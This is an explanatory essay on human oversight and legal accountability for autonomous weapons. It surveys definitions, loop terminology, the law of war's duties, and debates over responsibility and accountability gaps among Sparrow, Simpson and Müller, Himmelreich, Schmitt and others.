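# Human oversight and accountability for autonomous weapons

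## Autonomous weapons and the ways the law assigns blame

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some weapons that predate artificial intelligence fit this definition, such as landmines, which go off when someone steps on them without anyone choosing the victim, and the automatic guns that some warships use against incoming missiles. Newer designs can also move and recognize patterns, so a drone can search an area for something that resembles its target. When such a weapon kills a person whom the law protects, someone must be held responsible, but it may be hard to determine who. Military law can hold the soldier who attacked, a commander or the state responsible, but these rules developed for attacks in which a person chose the target.

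### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Every autonomous weapon works from a target profile, a sensor description of what to attack, such as the shape of a tank, the heat of an engine or the radio signal of a radar. Once activated, the weapon applies force when its sensors detect something that matches the profile. Neil Davison, an adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, explains in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that the person who activates the weapon therefore does not know specifically who or what it will strike, or precisely where and when.

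A targeting support system is software that proposes or ranks targets while a person formally approves each strike. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) excludes these systems from its definition of autonomous weapons, along with weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that someone has already chosen.

Official definitions of autonomous weapons are similar but differ in which weapons they include. The ICRC counts any weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, however crude the technology. The United States Department of Defense uses nearly the same words in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, and expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The UN's Group of Governmental Experts, which debated the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional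 Weapons, agreed in 2026 on a characterisation of *lethal* autonomous weapons only. Lundgren and Wood (2026) report in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this characterisation covers any system that can select and attack a target with lethal effect without a human operator intervening.

According to an unofficial, automatically generated United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained shortly before adoption that "capable" refers to what a system can do, regardless of its primary function or the purpose of its design. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must make the final call on each target. On the chair's reading, the Altius could well count as an autonomous weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions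 Don’t Need an Overhaul* treats it as a weapon that could be autonomous but that its users operate as a semi-autonomous one, meaning that it engages only targets an operator has selected.

From here on, "autonomous weapon" has the meaning given in the opening sentence, which is close to the American and Red Cross definitions, and it applies to a weapon as its users operate it. An Altius drone that waits for approval is therefore not an autonomous weapon, but it becomes one if the approval step is removed. Classifying weapons by how they are used seems more useful for assigning blame, because blame depends on what people did or failed to do.

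Lundgren and Wood complain that the usual definition of autonomous weapons covers so many systems, from landmines to missile interceptors, that it often confuses discussion. But narrower definitions can also cause problems. The British Ministry of Defence once reserved the term for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction", and could then say that it had none.

### Where people act in a strike

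Suppose an air force wants to destroy an enemy air-defence radar mounted on a truck somewhere in a valley. A person or a machine has to find the truck, identify it, decide to strike, attack, and assess the result. The table shows these steps for both kinds of system.

| Step | Targeting support system | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Software sifts drone video and radio signals and flags a truck | A munition circles over the valley until its sensor detects a radar signal |
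| Identify | Software rates the truck as a probable radar; an analyst checks the images | The onboard computer compares the signal with a stored library of enemy radars |
| Decide | An officer approves or refuses a strike on this truck | No one considers this truck; an officer decided earlier to launch against any matching radar in the valley |
| Attack | A pilot fires a missile at the truck | The munition dives on the signal |
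| Assess | Staff study images of the damage | Staff study images of the damage |

The right-hand column is modelled on a real weapon, the Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s. It is a loitering munition, a drone that waits in the air and destroys itself in the attack. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, uses the Harpy to show how much human work comes before the launch. People judged that active hostile radars are lawful targets, assembled the signal library and set how closely a signal must match it. They did not look at the particular radar that the Harpy hits. The weapon itself gathers the information about that radar, and breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting.

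So humans now make their decisions earlier and in more general terms. An officer who launches a Harpy can answer for the choice of valley, the hour, the signal library and the decision to use this weapon at all, while an officer who approves a strike on one truck can answer questions about that truck.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe the human role by its place in a "loop" of decisions. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody approves or supervises the attack, as with a buried mine. By these definitions, a targeting support system keeps a human in the loop, while an autonomous weapon has a human on the loop or out of it.

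US military policy does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although American officials often cite such a rule. Directive 3000.09 instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that American diplomats have described as deliberately flexible.

We can learn a person's position in the process from the labels, but little about what the person thinks. Imagine an officer who receives 120 proposed targets in a two-hour shift, which leaves one minute for each. If the screen shows only a cropped image and the software's own confidence score, the officer has no independent information to compare with the recommendation, so pressing "approve" records the officer's name but doesn't provide a check. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, makes this worse. To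 exercise judgement, the approver needs time, information besides the machine's conclusion, an understanding of how the software goes wrong, and real freedom to refuse.

A veto held by a person on the loop can be just as ineffective, because the ICRC notes that some autonomous weapons may select and engage targets too fast for the user to intervene.

A captain who switches on a ship's missile defences in an empty stretch of sea approves no individual shot, but may have thought hard about what could fly into range. Most existing autonomous weapons have been used in similar conditions. According to the ICRC, armed forces generally use them against military objects such as missiles and radars, mostly where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers, and almost always with a supervisor who can intervene. Mines are the exception. The ICRC worries that mobile weapons, new kinds of target and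 AI-based targeting are eroding those limits.

### Three duties in every attack

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law (IHL), governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its duties apply to attacks.

*Distinction* means attacking only fighters and military objects, not civilians or civilian objects. Wounded or surrendering soldiers are also off limits, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Whether they are doing so can depend on intent. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell for himself remains protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy may be a lawful target while he does it. A sensor would register the same movements in both cases. Objects can also change status. A civilian lorry that an army borrows to carry troops is a military objective while it is used that way.

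*Proportionality* forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. If the radar truck stands beside a crowded clinic, the attacker has to weigh the likely deaths against the value of destroying that radar on that day. The test depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, so a strike can be lawful even if it kills civilians, or unlawful even if it kills nobody.

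*Precautions* are the practical steps that put the other two duties into effect. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. In the ICRC's view, a commander cannot plead that an autonomous weapon made a precaution impossible if another available weapon would have allowed it.

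These duties bind people and states. A machine has no legal obligations to breach, and no court can try it. The rules on precautions address "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC insists that commanders and combatants must judge the lawfulness of their attacks and remain accountable for that judgement. Sari agrees that the law places its obligations on human beings, but disagrees with the ICRC about when they can fulfil them.

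The ICRC considers an attack by an autonomous weapon to begin when the weapon is activated. At that moment, the user must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period of operation, will be lawful. This is realistic only under tight limits on targets, place and time, which the ICRC wants a treaty to impose.

Sari objects that part of the duty to verify a target cannot be completed before the weapon is activated. He divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law, and confirming that the object about to be struck matches that classification. Before launch, an officer can establish that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but not that the vehicle the sensor will detect an hour later is a rocket launcher "rather than an ice-cream van". Sari argues that if people had to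 make every legal determination before activation, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, which the ICRC does not claim.

The ICRC's and Sari's positions are perhaps closer than they look. The ICRC accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks, provided that a person judges whether those processes are good enough for the attack to be lawful. Sari would let a system perform part of the verification only if the operator can anticipate how it will perform and can account afterwards for what it did. Under either approach, an investigator would examine the choice to rely on the machine. The ICRC's approach is stricter because it requires the user to vouch in advance for every possible strike, whereas Sari's requires the user to have good grounds for trusting the system with the task.

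### Three routes to accountability

A duty that binds a person is separate from the procedures for holding that person to account, which the ICRC's paper expressly leaves outside its scope. A single unlawful strike can open any or all of three routes to accountability.

**Direct criminal liability** falls on a person who carries out or orders a criminal attack. A prosecutor has to prove both the forbidden conduct and the mental element, which is the intent, knowledge or carelessness that the crime requires. A gunner who fires at people he knows to be civilians commits a war crime, but one who honestly took them for enemy soldiers generally does not, even if he made a bad mistake. When an autonomous weapon hits a bus, the person who launched it may never have had that bus in mind, so the case depends on what he knew about the risk and whether the crime covers recklessness. Courts and statutes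 differ on whether recklessness is enough.

**Command responsibility** makes commanders criminally liable, even if they ordered no crime, when they knew or had reason to know that subordinates under their effective control were committing crimes or about to do so, and failed to prevent or punish them. Effective control means the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes. The doctrine assumes a subordinate who commits a crime, and whether it can extend to a machine is contested. Just Security describes a hard case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation, which scatters in the roughly twenty minutes before the drones arrive. The swarm then hunts for single tanks and violates the law of war in doing so. It is unclear whether, or how, command responsibility would apply to the commander who approved the original target.

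**State responsibility** is a state's duty under international law to answer for wrongful acts attributable to it and to repair the harm. The acts of a state's armed forces count as the state's own, so a claimant does not normally need to show which officer was guilty. The state may have to end the violation, apologize or pay compensation. However, no one goes to prison under state responsibility, and victims often have no court where they can sue a foreign state.

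### Two different gaps

Writers on autonomous weapons often confuse two claims about "gaps". The *responsibility gap* is the moral claim that no person can fairly be blamed for what an autonomous system did. The *accountability gap* is the legal and practical claim that no person can be held to account, whether or not someone is morally at fault.

A responsibility gap and an accountability gap can each exist without the other. Suppose an officer launches a Harpy-type munition without checking whether a civilian airport's radar would match its signal library, and people at the airport die. The officer is plainly to blame, so there is no responsibility gap. But if the applicable criminal law does not punish that degree of carelessness, or the army never investigates, nobody is held to account, which leaves an accountability gap.

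Suppose that the designers, testers and commander all took every reasonable care and the weapon still hit the airport, through a fault that none of them could have foreseen. Perhaps no one deserves blame, but a legislature could still have made a named officer answerable for whatever the weapon did, with the loss of his command as the penalty. That officer would then be held to account and, if no one is to blame, would not deserve the penalty. A legal reform can close an accountability gap by naming someone in advance, but whether it is fair to punish that person is a separate question.

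## The view that autonomy leaves nobody to blame

Some philosophers argue that once a weapon is autonomous enough, neither its makers nor its users deserve the blame for what it does, and that this alone makes it wrong to use.

This view starts from an older idea about war. The American political philosopher Michael Walzer wrote in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that there can be "no justice in war if there are not, ultimately ...". The last part of the book examines the responsibility of political leaders, citizens, soldiers and officers, with cases such as the My Lai massacre in Vietnam. A rule against killing prisoners does little if nobody has to keep it and nobody answers for breaking it. In Walzer's cases people did the killing, and the difficulty was how to divide the blame among a soldier, his officers and the politicians above them. When an autonomous weapon does the killing, there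 may be nobody to blame.

### Machines that learn

The phrase "responsibility gap" goes back to Andreas Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. We normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does. Matthias thought this unfair for machines that learn, such as those built on neural networks, which adjust themselves in response to examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. He argued that because nobody can predict what such a machine will do, "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. In his view, society could either give up these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

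If the radar-hunting Harpy dives on the wrong radar, an investigator can look for the faulty entry in its signal library and ask who put it there. A neural network trained on thousands of images of vehicles has no such entry. If the network also keeps learning in the field, the software that picks targets is no longer quite what the engineers tested.

Matthias's argument is about predicting what a machine will do on a particular occasion, but people can often predict how frequently something will go wrong without knowing when. An army could freeze the software before deployment and measure its error rate over many trials. Later writers disagree about whether knowing the error rate is enough to make someone responsible for a particular error.

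### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the worry to war. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the direction of a sophisticated artificial intelligence, which bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. He stipulates that nothing malfunctioned. The system had full knowledge of the situation and had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much or that the bombing would frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom we should try instead, and his argument runs as follows:

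1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmer cannot fairly answer for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does.
3. The commander who ordered its use cannot fairly answer for it either.
4. The machine cannot answer for anything.
5. Therefore it is wrong to use such a weapon in war.

Sparrow defends premise 1 mainly by appealing to respect. He thinks the least we owe an enemy is that someone accepts responsibility for the decision to kill him, and that without this we treat him "like vermin". The dead man's relatives are also entitled to know who was responsible and why he was killed. Sparrow adds a practical argument that courts cannot prosecute war crimes if nobody can identify the criminals. He accepts that perhaps nobody is at fault in an accident, but objects to weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible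 to hold anyone responsible. He thinks anti-personnel mines are already such weapons.

Sparrow accepts that negligent programmers are to blame, but he gives two reasons why careful ones are not. If they warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the buyer took on that risk. And a system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

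Armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire answers for the shells that land off target, because he accepted that risk when he gave the order. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for weapons that are merely unpredictable. He thinks it fails once the machine really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what it does without determining it. In his view, punishing the officer would mean punishing him for decisions he did not control. Sparrow's argument depends heavily on the difference between being unpredictable and choosing, a difference he concedes must remain "somewhat mysterious".

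Sparrow holds that we can blame a machine only if we could in principle punish it, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. We could lock a robot up or destroy it, but this would count as punishment only if we would believe we had seriously wronged the robot should it turn out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever meet this test. A machine that did would be a moral person, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone, because its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death.

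The argument covers fewer weapons than its title suggests. Sparrow says that the autonomous weapons of his day remained comparable to artillery, so the argument would seem not to cover the Harpy. He also accepts that having a person approve each attack avoids the problem in the short to medium term. He doubts that this approval step will last, because combat is becoming too fast for human reactions and an enemy can jam the radio link. A version of the problem also arises when a person still makes the decision. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose computer sorts the radar data and displays each aircraft as an icon marked friend or foe. If the icon is wrong, the pilot bases the decision on a mistaken judgement that somebody or something else made.

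### The comparison with child soldiers

Sparrow's premises can look inconsistent because they require a weapon autonomous enough to relieve its commander of responsibility but not autonomous enough to bear responsibility itself. He answers that children are already agents of this kind.

A child soldier makes real decisions, so the officer who sends him out does not fully control what he does. But the child does not understand the moral meaning of killing well enough to deserve punishment for it. Sparrow adds that the question of who is responsible would remain even if the child were reliable, and a child assassin might be a surer way to kill a particular person than a bomb dropped from a great height. He places children in a region with fuzzy edges between things like artillery shells, which only transmit someone else's decision, and adults, who answer for themselves. Sparrow thinks that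 autonomous weapons could easily enter this region, but finds it hard to imagine them becoming responsible for their actions as adults are.

An army could declare that the commanding officer is responsible, as the law often does with borderline cases. Sparrow replies that this gives the enemy someone to hold responsible but risks treating the officer unjustly. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a sufficiently senior person could accept the responsibility in advance, so that at least nobody else would have imposed it on him.

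### The campaigners' version

Human rights organisations turned the philosophers' worry into a legal argument for a ban. Human Rights Watch (2012) warned of an "accountability gap", and the organisation set out the case at length in *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. *Mind the Gap* covers weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. It excludes weapons whose operator effectively reviews each target and can veto the strike, so it covers a narrower class of weapons than the American directive does.

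Human Rights Watch accepts that a person who deploys an autonomous weapon intending to kill civilians commits a crime. It argues that almost everyone else would escape criminal responsibility, because programmers and operators would lack the necessary mental element and command responsibility is poorly suited to machines. This would undermine three purposes of accountability.

Deterrence works on people who weigh the consequences before they act. Human Rights Watch cites research that links more certain consequences with fewer offences. No penalty can deter a robot, and the people who deploy it have less reason to be careful if they expect no penalty for themselves.

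Retribution shows victims that someone wronged them and that their rights count. Naming the individual offender also prevents collective blame, which can lead to revenge and make reconciliation harder.

Redress means compensation, usually through a civil lawsuit. Human Rights Watch takes the United States as its example and finds that the armed forces are immune from lawsuits over policy choices (which probably include the choice of weapons), wartime combat activities and acts in foreign countries. Contractors share much of this protection if they built the weapon to the government's specifications and did not deliberately mislead the government. If these immunities did not block a lawsuit, the victim's family would still have to prove that complex software was defective. A no-fault fund could pay the family without that proof, but Human Rights Watch does not regard payment without blame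 as accountability.

The point about lawsuits is accurate but shows little about autonomy, since a family whose relatives were killed by a piloted bomber would face the same immunity for combat activities. Human Rights Watch also concedes that it would be relatively easy to hold the state responsible, and limits its argument to persons. This makes its argument depend more on current law than Sparrow's does, since a new crime of careless deployment would weaken Human Rights Watch's argument but not Sparrow's.

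In 2016, the legal scholar John Danaher named the retributive part of the complaint the "retribution gap". Himmelreich (2019) summarises it in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* as the situation in which people feel an urge to punish after a terrible harm but can find no culpable wrongdoer. Compensation and better software do not satisfy that urge. But wanting somebody to punish doesn't show that anybody deserves it, and an army under public pressure might punish whichever officer was nearest to the launch, which would be the injustice that Sparrow fears.

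### Whether every death needs someone to blame

Many defenders of autonomous weapons, such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin, think that armies may use them if fewer people die as a result. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend the weapons without assuming this. Like Sparrow, they hold that saving some people does not by itself justify wronging others.

Simpson and Müller first use the comparison with children to argue against premise 3. They agree that responsibility gaps can occur. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and murdered the toddler James Bulger, and if the boys' parents could not have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible for his death. The Lord's Resistance Army, an armed group that operated in Uganda and neighbouring countries, also turned children into killers by abducting and arming them, but its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult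 lieutenants are plainly responsible for those killings. Handing a dangerous task to someone who is not quite competent is negligent, like giving a learner the car keys and staying at home. They argue that commanders and politicians who deploy a nearly autonomous weapon would be negligent in the same way.

Sparrow could give a good answer. Kony is to blame because arming children is wrong to begin with. If deploying a nearly autonomous weapon is negligent in the same way, we can blame whoever deployed it, but only by agreeing that they should not have used it, which is close to what Sparrow set out to prove. If thorough testing makes the deployment reasonable, it is no longer negligent, and we must again look for someone to blame.

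For weapons with less autonomy, whose programmers have fixed their aims, Simpson and Müller accept this last consequence. They explain it with the idea of a *tolerance level*, the degree of reliability a system ought to have. If a bridge built for vehicles of up to five tons collapses under a seven-ton lorry, we blame the driver. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, we blame the builder, and probably the inspector as well. But if a once-in-300-years flood sweeps it away, perhaps nobody is to blame, because a bridge strong enough to survive would have cost money better spent elsewhere.

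Weapons would work similarly. Public authorities would set the standard, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapon only within its limits. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the deaths that followed. But if the proper standard allowed a weapon to attack one non-combatant for every hundred combatants, and everyone did their part, nobody would be to blame for that one death. Somebody might still owe compensation, as the maker of a useful malaria drug might owe it to the rare patient who suffers hallucinations.

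So Simpson and Müller reject premise 1 if it means that someone must be blameworthy for every wrongful death. Sparrow's version is weaker. He tolerates accidents and condemns only weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, and a weapon that does so in one death out of a hundred does not typically do so. He could reply that nobody expects an accident, whereas an army that fields this weapon has accepted in advance a certain number of deaths for which no one will be responsible.

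To judge whether that can be justified to the people who might die, Simpson and Müller borrow a principle from the philosopher James Lenman. Those who impose a risk must take all reasonable precautions for the safety of each person affected and be able to justify the risk to each of them. The table gives their examples, for a population of 20 million.

| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
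|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than policy E, but it makes a million people five times less safe than if nobody had acted, for the benefit of the rest. Policy G is unequal too, but it makes everybody safer. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could resemble G. The attacker's soldiers would leave the battlefield and face no risk, and the enemy's civilians would face less risk than human soldiers would have posed. Simpson and Müller favor regulating these weapons rather than banning them, and they require the danger to civilians to be both lower than with an all-human force and as low as the technology allows.

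It is uncertain whether any weapon would meet the first condition. Simpson and Müller report that Arkin expects the risk to civilians to fall and that Noel Sharkey, another roboticist, expects it to rise. Simpson and Müller think the condition is easiest to meet in the air, under water and on nearly uninhabited land, but they suggest that a weapon could also patrol parts of Syria and attack pick-up trucks that have heavy machine guns mounted on the back.

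Suppose that such a weapon lowered the average risk to Syrian civilians but sometimes mistook a farmer's load of pipes for a gun. Farmers who carry pipes might then face more danger than they did from human soldiers, like the unlucky million under policy F. The principle that Simpson and Müller accept therefore requires a lower risk for each group that the weapon might confuse with its targets, not just a lower average.

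They also admit that governments may be more willing to go to war if weapons reduce the risk to their own soldiers. Comparing these weapons with human soldiers does not account for civilians caught in wars that would not otherwise have happened.

Even if their argument succeeds, nobody is blameworthy for some deaths, so a retribution gap remains. The law could still make somebody liable for every failure, whether or not that person was at fault. Human Rights Watch says that such strict liability would provide compensation but no deterrence. Simpson and Müller think the incentive might prevent many unjust deaths. Their view seems more plausible, since an officer or manufacturer who has to pay for every mistake has a reason to avoid them.

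None of this addresses Sparrow's claim about respect, which he developed in a later article. Simpson and Müller reply that what counts as disrespect is largely a matter of convention. Artillery crews kill distant people they never see, and few now think this disrespectful. A reply to that article, *Robots and Respect* (2016), also denies that autonomous weapons differ in this way from weapons that armies already accept. If these critics are right, premise 1 loses its main support, though the relatives' claim to an explanation does not seem to depend on convention.

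### What a commander controls

Johannes Himmelreich grants Sparrow more than Simpson and Müller do. He assumes that a responsibility gap would be a serious problem and that nobody is responsible for what they cannot control. But he argues that commanders have the relevant kind of control, so he rejects premise 3.

Himmelreich sets a demanding test for control. A commander controls an outcome if he could give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and the outcome would not occur without that order. An officer who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time easily meets this test. An officer who orders it to patrol a large region and engage legitimate targets does not control whether it bombs a particular column of soldiers, since on a slightly different day it might have bombed another column, or nothing. He does control whether people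 in the region face the risk of being bombed, since the weapon bombs nobody if he withholds the order.

Himmelreich supports this with two cases. In one, a killer has two victims at his mercy and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. He doesn't control which of them dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. In the other case, nobody intends harm. The head of a mountain rescue service, knowing the dangers, sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger die. She may not be to blame, but she still has to explain why she took the risk, and perhaps apologise.

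A defender of the responsibility gap might argue that the commander, even if in control, could not have foreseen the error. Himmelreich finds this unpersuasive, because everyone knows that both soldiers and machines misidentify targets, and armies would test a weapon and tell its users how often it fails. His reply works well for familiar mistakes but is weaker for a failure that no test revealed, where the commander knew only that something might go wrong.

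Himmelreich describes the outcome that the commander controls as "some targets are bombed or no targets are bombed", which is true whenever the weapon is deployed. Control over that outcome therefore amounts to little more than control over deployment, which Sparrow never denied the officer has. Sparrow denies that choosing to deploy the weapon makes the officer responsible for the killing that follows. Himmelreich agrees that the commander is not responsible for the particular bombing, but holds him responsible for taking the risk, and argues that this captures most of what we mean when we blame him for the deaths.

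The disagreement then depends on what kind of responsibility premise 1 requires. Himmelreich mainly defends answerability, the duty to explain and justify what one did. He says that negligence or recklessness would also make the commander blameworthy, but leaves open what else would. A commander who took a reasonable risk owes the relatives an explanation but deserves no punishment, so the retribution gap remains. He can tell them why he sent the weapon to that region and what he knew about its errors, which is much of what Sparrow says they are owed, but he may be unable to explain why it attacked the surrendering soldiers.

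## The view that commanders remain answerable under existing law

Many military lawyers think that people are still accountable for what an autonomous weapon does. Nobody may have chosen the bus that the weapon hit, but somebody decided to field the weapon, and somebody chose where to launch it, for how long, and against what target profile. These lawyers would judge the launch by the rules that already apply to an officer who orders artillery fire or lays a minefield. Himmelreich reaches a similar conclusion from a theory of control, which the lawyers don't need because they ask only whether existing law gives courts and armies enough to hold people accountable.

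### The decision to launch

Michael Schmitt, then chair of the international law department at the US Naval War College, set out the argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), a reply to Human Rights Watch's 2012 report. He thought that a person who does not control a particular engagement can still be responsible for it, and that Human Rights Watch had wrongly assumed otherwise.

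Someone has to program the weapon, and a person who programs it to commit war crimes must answer for them. Schmitt considers misuse of the weapon much more likely than such programming. His example is a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. An operator who uses it where the two are mixed commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack, and a commander who orders the attack is also guilty. In both cases, he adds, command responsibility extends to superiors who failed to prevent or punish the crime.

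The crime in such a case is using that weapon in that place, as it would be if a gunner fired unguided rockets into a crowded town. The prosecutor therefore does not have to show that anybody selected the victims.

Commanders also have duties before the launch, under the rules on precautions. Schmitt says that the attacker must use a surveillance drone if it could narrow down the enemy's location and the army can spare one. The attacker must also cut transmission lines rather than bomb electrical substations if that would disrupt the enemy as much with less danger to civilians. Schmitt gives most weight to the duty to choose the least harmful weapon. Using an autonomous weapon is unlawful when a weapon under human control would do less damage to civilians, achieve the same aim and pose no significant risk to its operator.

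An investigator can check each of these choices without knowing anything about the weapon's software. But a breach is not always a crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, does not list a failure to take precautions among its war crimes, so the state may be responsible for the breach while no officer faces international prosecution.

In *Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Charles Dunlap, a Duke University law professor and retired American general, responds to Human Rights Watch's complaint in *Mind the Gap* that neither criminal nor civil law "guarantees adequate accountability" for the people involved. He argues that nobody can guarantee accountability, but that "sufficient legal tools" exist to impose it when appropriate. In his view, the law that covers other weapons also covers autonomous ones. Dunlap is right that no legal system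 guarantees a conviction, but the existence of legal tools does not show how well they would work in the cases that worry Human Rights Watch most, where nobody intended any harm.

The United States officially takes the same position. Its 2012 directive required everyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to act with "appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war. The government later included a similar standard in a non-binding political declaration on military AI. Fifty-four states had endorsed the declaration by the time the paper *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* was written to support its working group on accountability.

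### How much a commander has to know

It seems unfair to judge a commander on a launch decision if he had no idea what the weapon would do. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) tried to work out what a commander needs to know by looking at how people control existing weapons.

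Horowitz and Scharre describe a person in a room who presses a button whenever a light comes on, and each press fires a weapon. The person has no information with which to judge the attack. But Horowitz and Scharre think a fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range is in control, even though sensors and computers supply everything he sees of the target and a computer steers the missile. He combines the sensor data with what he knows about the weapon, the possible targets and the situation, and judges whether the attack is lawful.

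From cases like these they derive three conditions for meaningful human control, the much-disputed standard for how far people must understand and be able to limit a weapon's use of force:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Designers, testers and trainers have made sure that operators can control the weapon effectively.

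A commander who meets these conditions can be accountable without personally firing the weapon. If one person picks the target and another fires, each is accountable for their own part.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on military robots, proposed a stricter standard: a commander must have full awareness of the target area and a means of rapidly suspending the attack. Horowitz and Scharre object that armies have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that even a thrown rock cannot be called back. Since most accepted weapons would fail this standard, it would do little to identify what is new about autonomous ones.

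Their conditions also limit the launch-decision argument, because a commander who lacks the necessary information does not meet them. Horowitz and Scharre accept that a malfunctioning weapon could strike the wrong target and leave nobody responsible. They cite the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. They conclude that more research is needed on how to ensure accountability in different settings.

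### Attacks that nobody intended

Schmitt's operator is easy to convict because he knows that civilians are present and that the weapon cannot recognise them. It would be harder to convict an officer whose weapon destroyed a bus if the weapon had performed well in tests and the officer had good reason to expect only military vehicles on the road.

In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof bases her objection on cases where an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or shoot down a passenger jet without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. War crimes require that mental element, so she concludes that nobody could be criminally liable in such cases, and she thinks that nobody should be.

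Schmitt's defenders can accept all of this. If an artillery officer takes every reasonable precaution and a shell still kills a family, he has committed no crime either, and few people call that a gap in the law. Schmitt stresses that the law of war requires reasonableness, not perfection, from both people and machines. But Crootof expects autonomous weapons to cause such disasters eventually, and she thinks someone should owe compensation when they do, even if no one should go to prison.

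A weapon's unpredictability can help either the prosecution or the defence. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) argues that intent, knowledge and recklessness become especially hard to prove when a weapon behaves unpredictably because it has learned something new or misread its sensors. But Overcash (2024) points out that a commander could breach international law by deploying a weapon without fully understanding whether it will act predictably, or with a known programming fault that makes it erratic. An officer therefore has a weak defence if he knew that the weapon was unpredictable, but a good one if his superiors assured him that it was reliable. In the second case, investigators then turn to the people who gave the assurance.

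### Military offences that punish carelessness

Defenders of existing law argue that military criminal law covers many careless launches that are not war crimes. It punishes soldiers for neglecting their duties whether or not they meant any harm.

Under Article 92 of the American Uniform Code of Military Justice, a court-martial can convict a service member of dereliction of duty who had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known about it, and failed through neglect to perform it. The article also prohibits disobeying lawful orders and regulations.

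Suppose an army's operating instructions forbid launching a certain drone over snow, because engineers have tested its recognition software only on bare ground. An officer skims the instructions and launches the drone in January, and it destroys an ambulance. To convict him of a war crime, a prosecutor would have to prove at least that he consciously ran the risk of hitting protected people, and some courts would require more. To convict him of dereliction of duty, the prosecutor would have to prove that the instruction existed, that the officer should have known about it, and that he neglected it. The army could also relieve him of command or end his career without a trial.

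This covers much of what Human Rights Watch feared would go unpunished, but it has several weaknesses. The maximum sentence for negligent dereliction is only months, far below the penalties for war crimes. The officer is convicted of failing the army rather than of wronging the people in the ambulance, which does little for victims who want recognition of what happened to them. The armed forces decide whether to charge their own members. Military law generally does not apply to a civilian engineer at the company that trained the software.

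Dereliction also requires that someone has defined the duty. If no instruction had mentioned snow, the officer in the example might not have neglected any duty. Deveraux (2026), a monograph on how the American military should use lethal autonomous weapons, identifies their use as a gap in defence policy and proposes rules on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), published by DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute, claims that any accountability gap comes from deliberate or negligent institutional choices, not from the technology. This is plausible for the officer and the snow, since an army can write and enforce the instruction. It is less reassuring when an army prefers not to, because the army would have to investigate its own choice.

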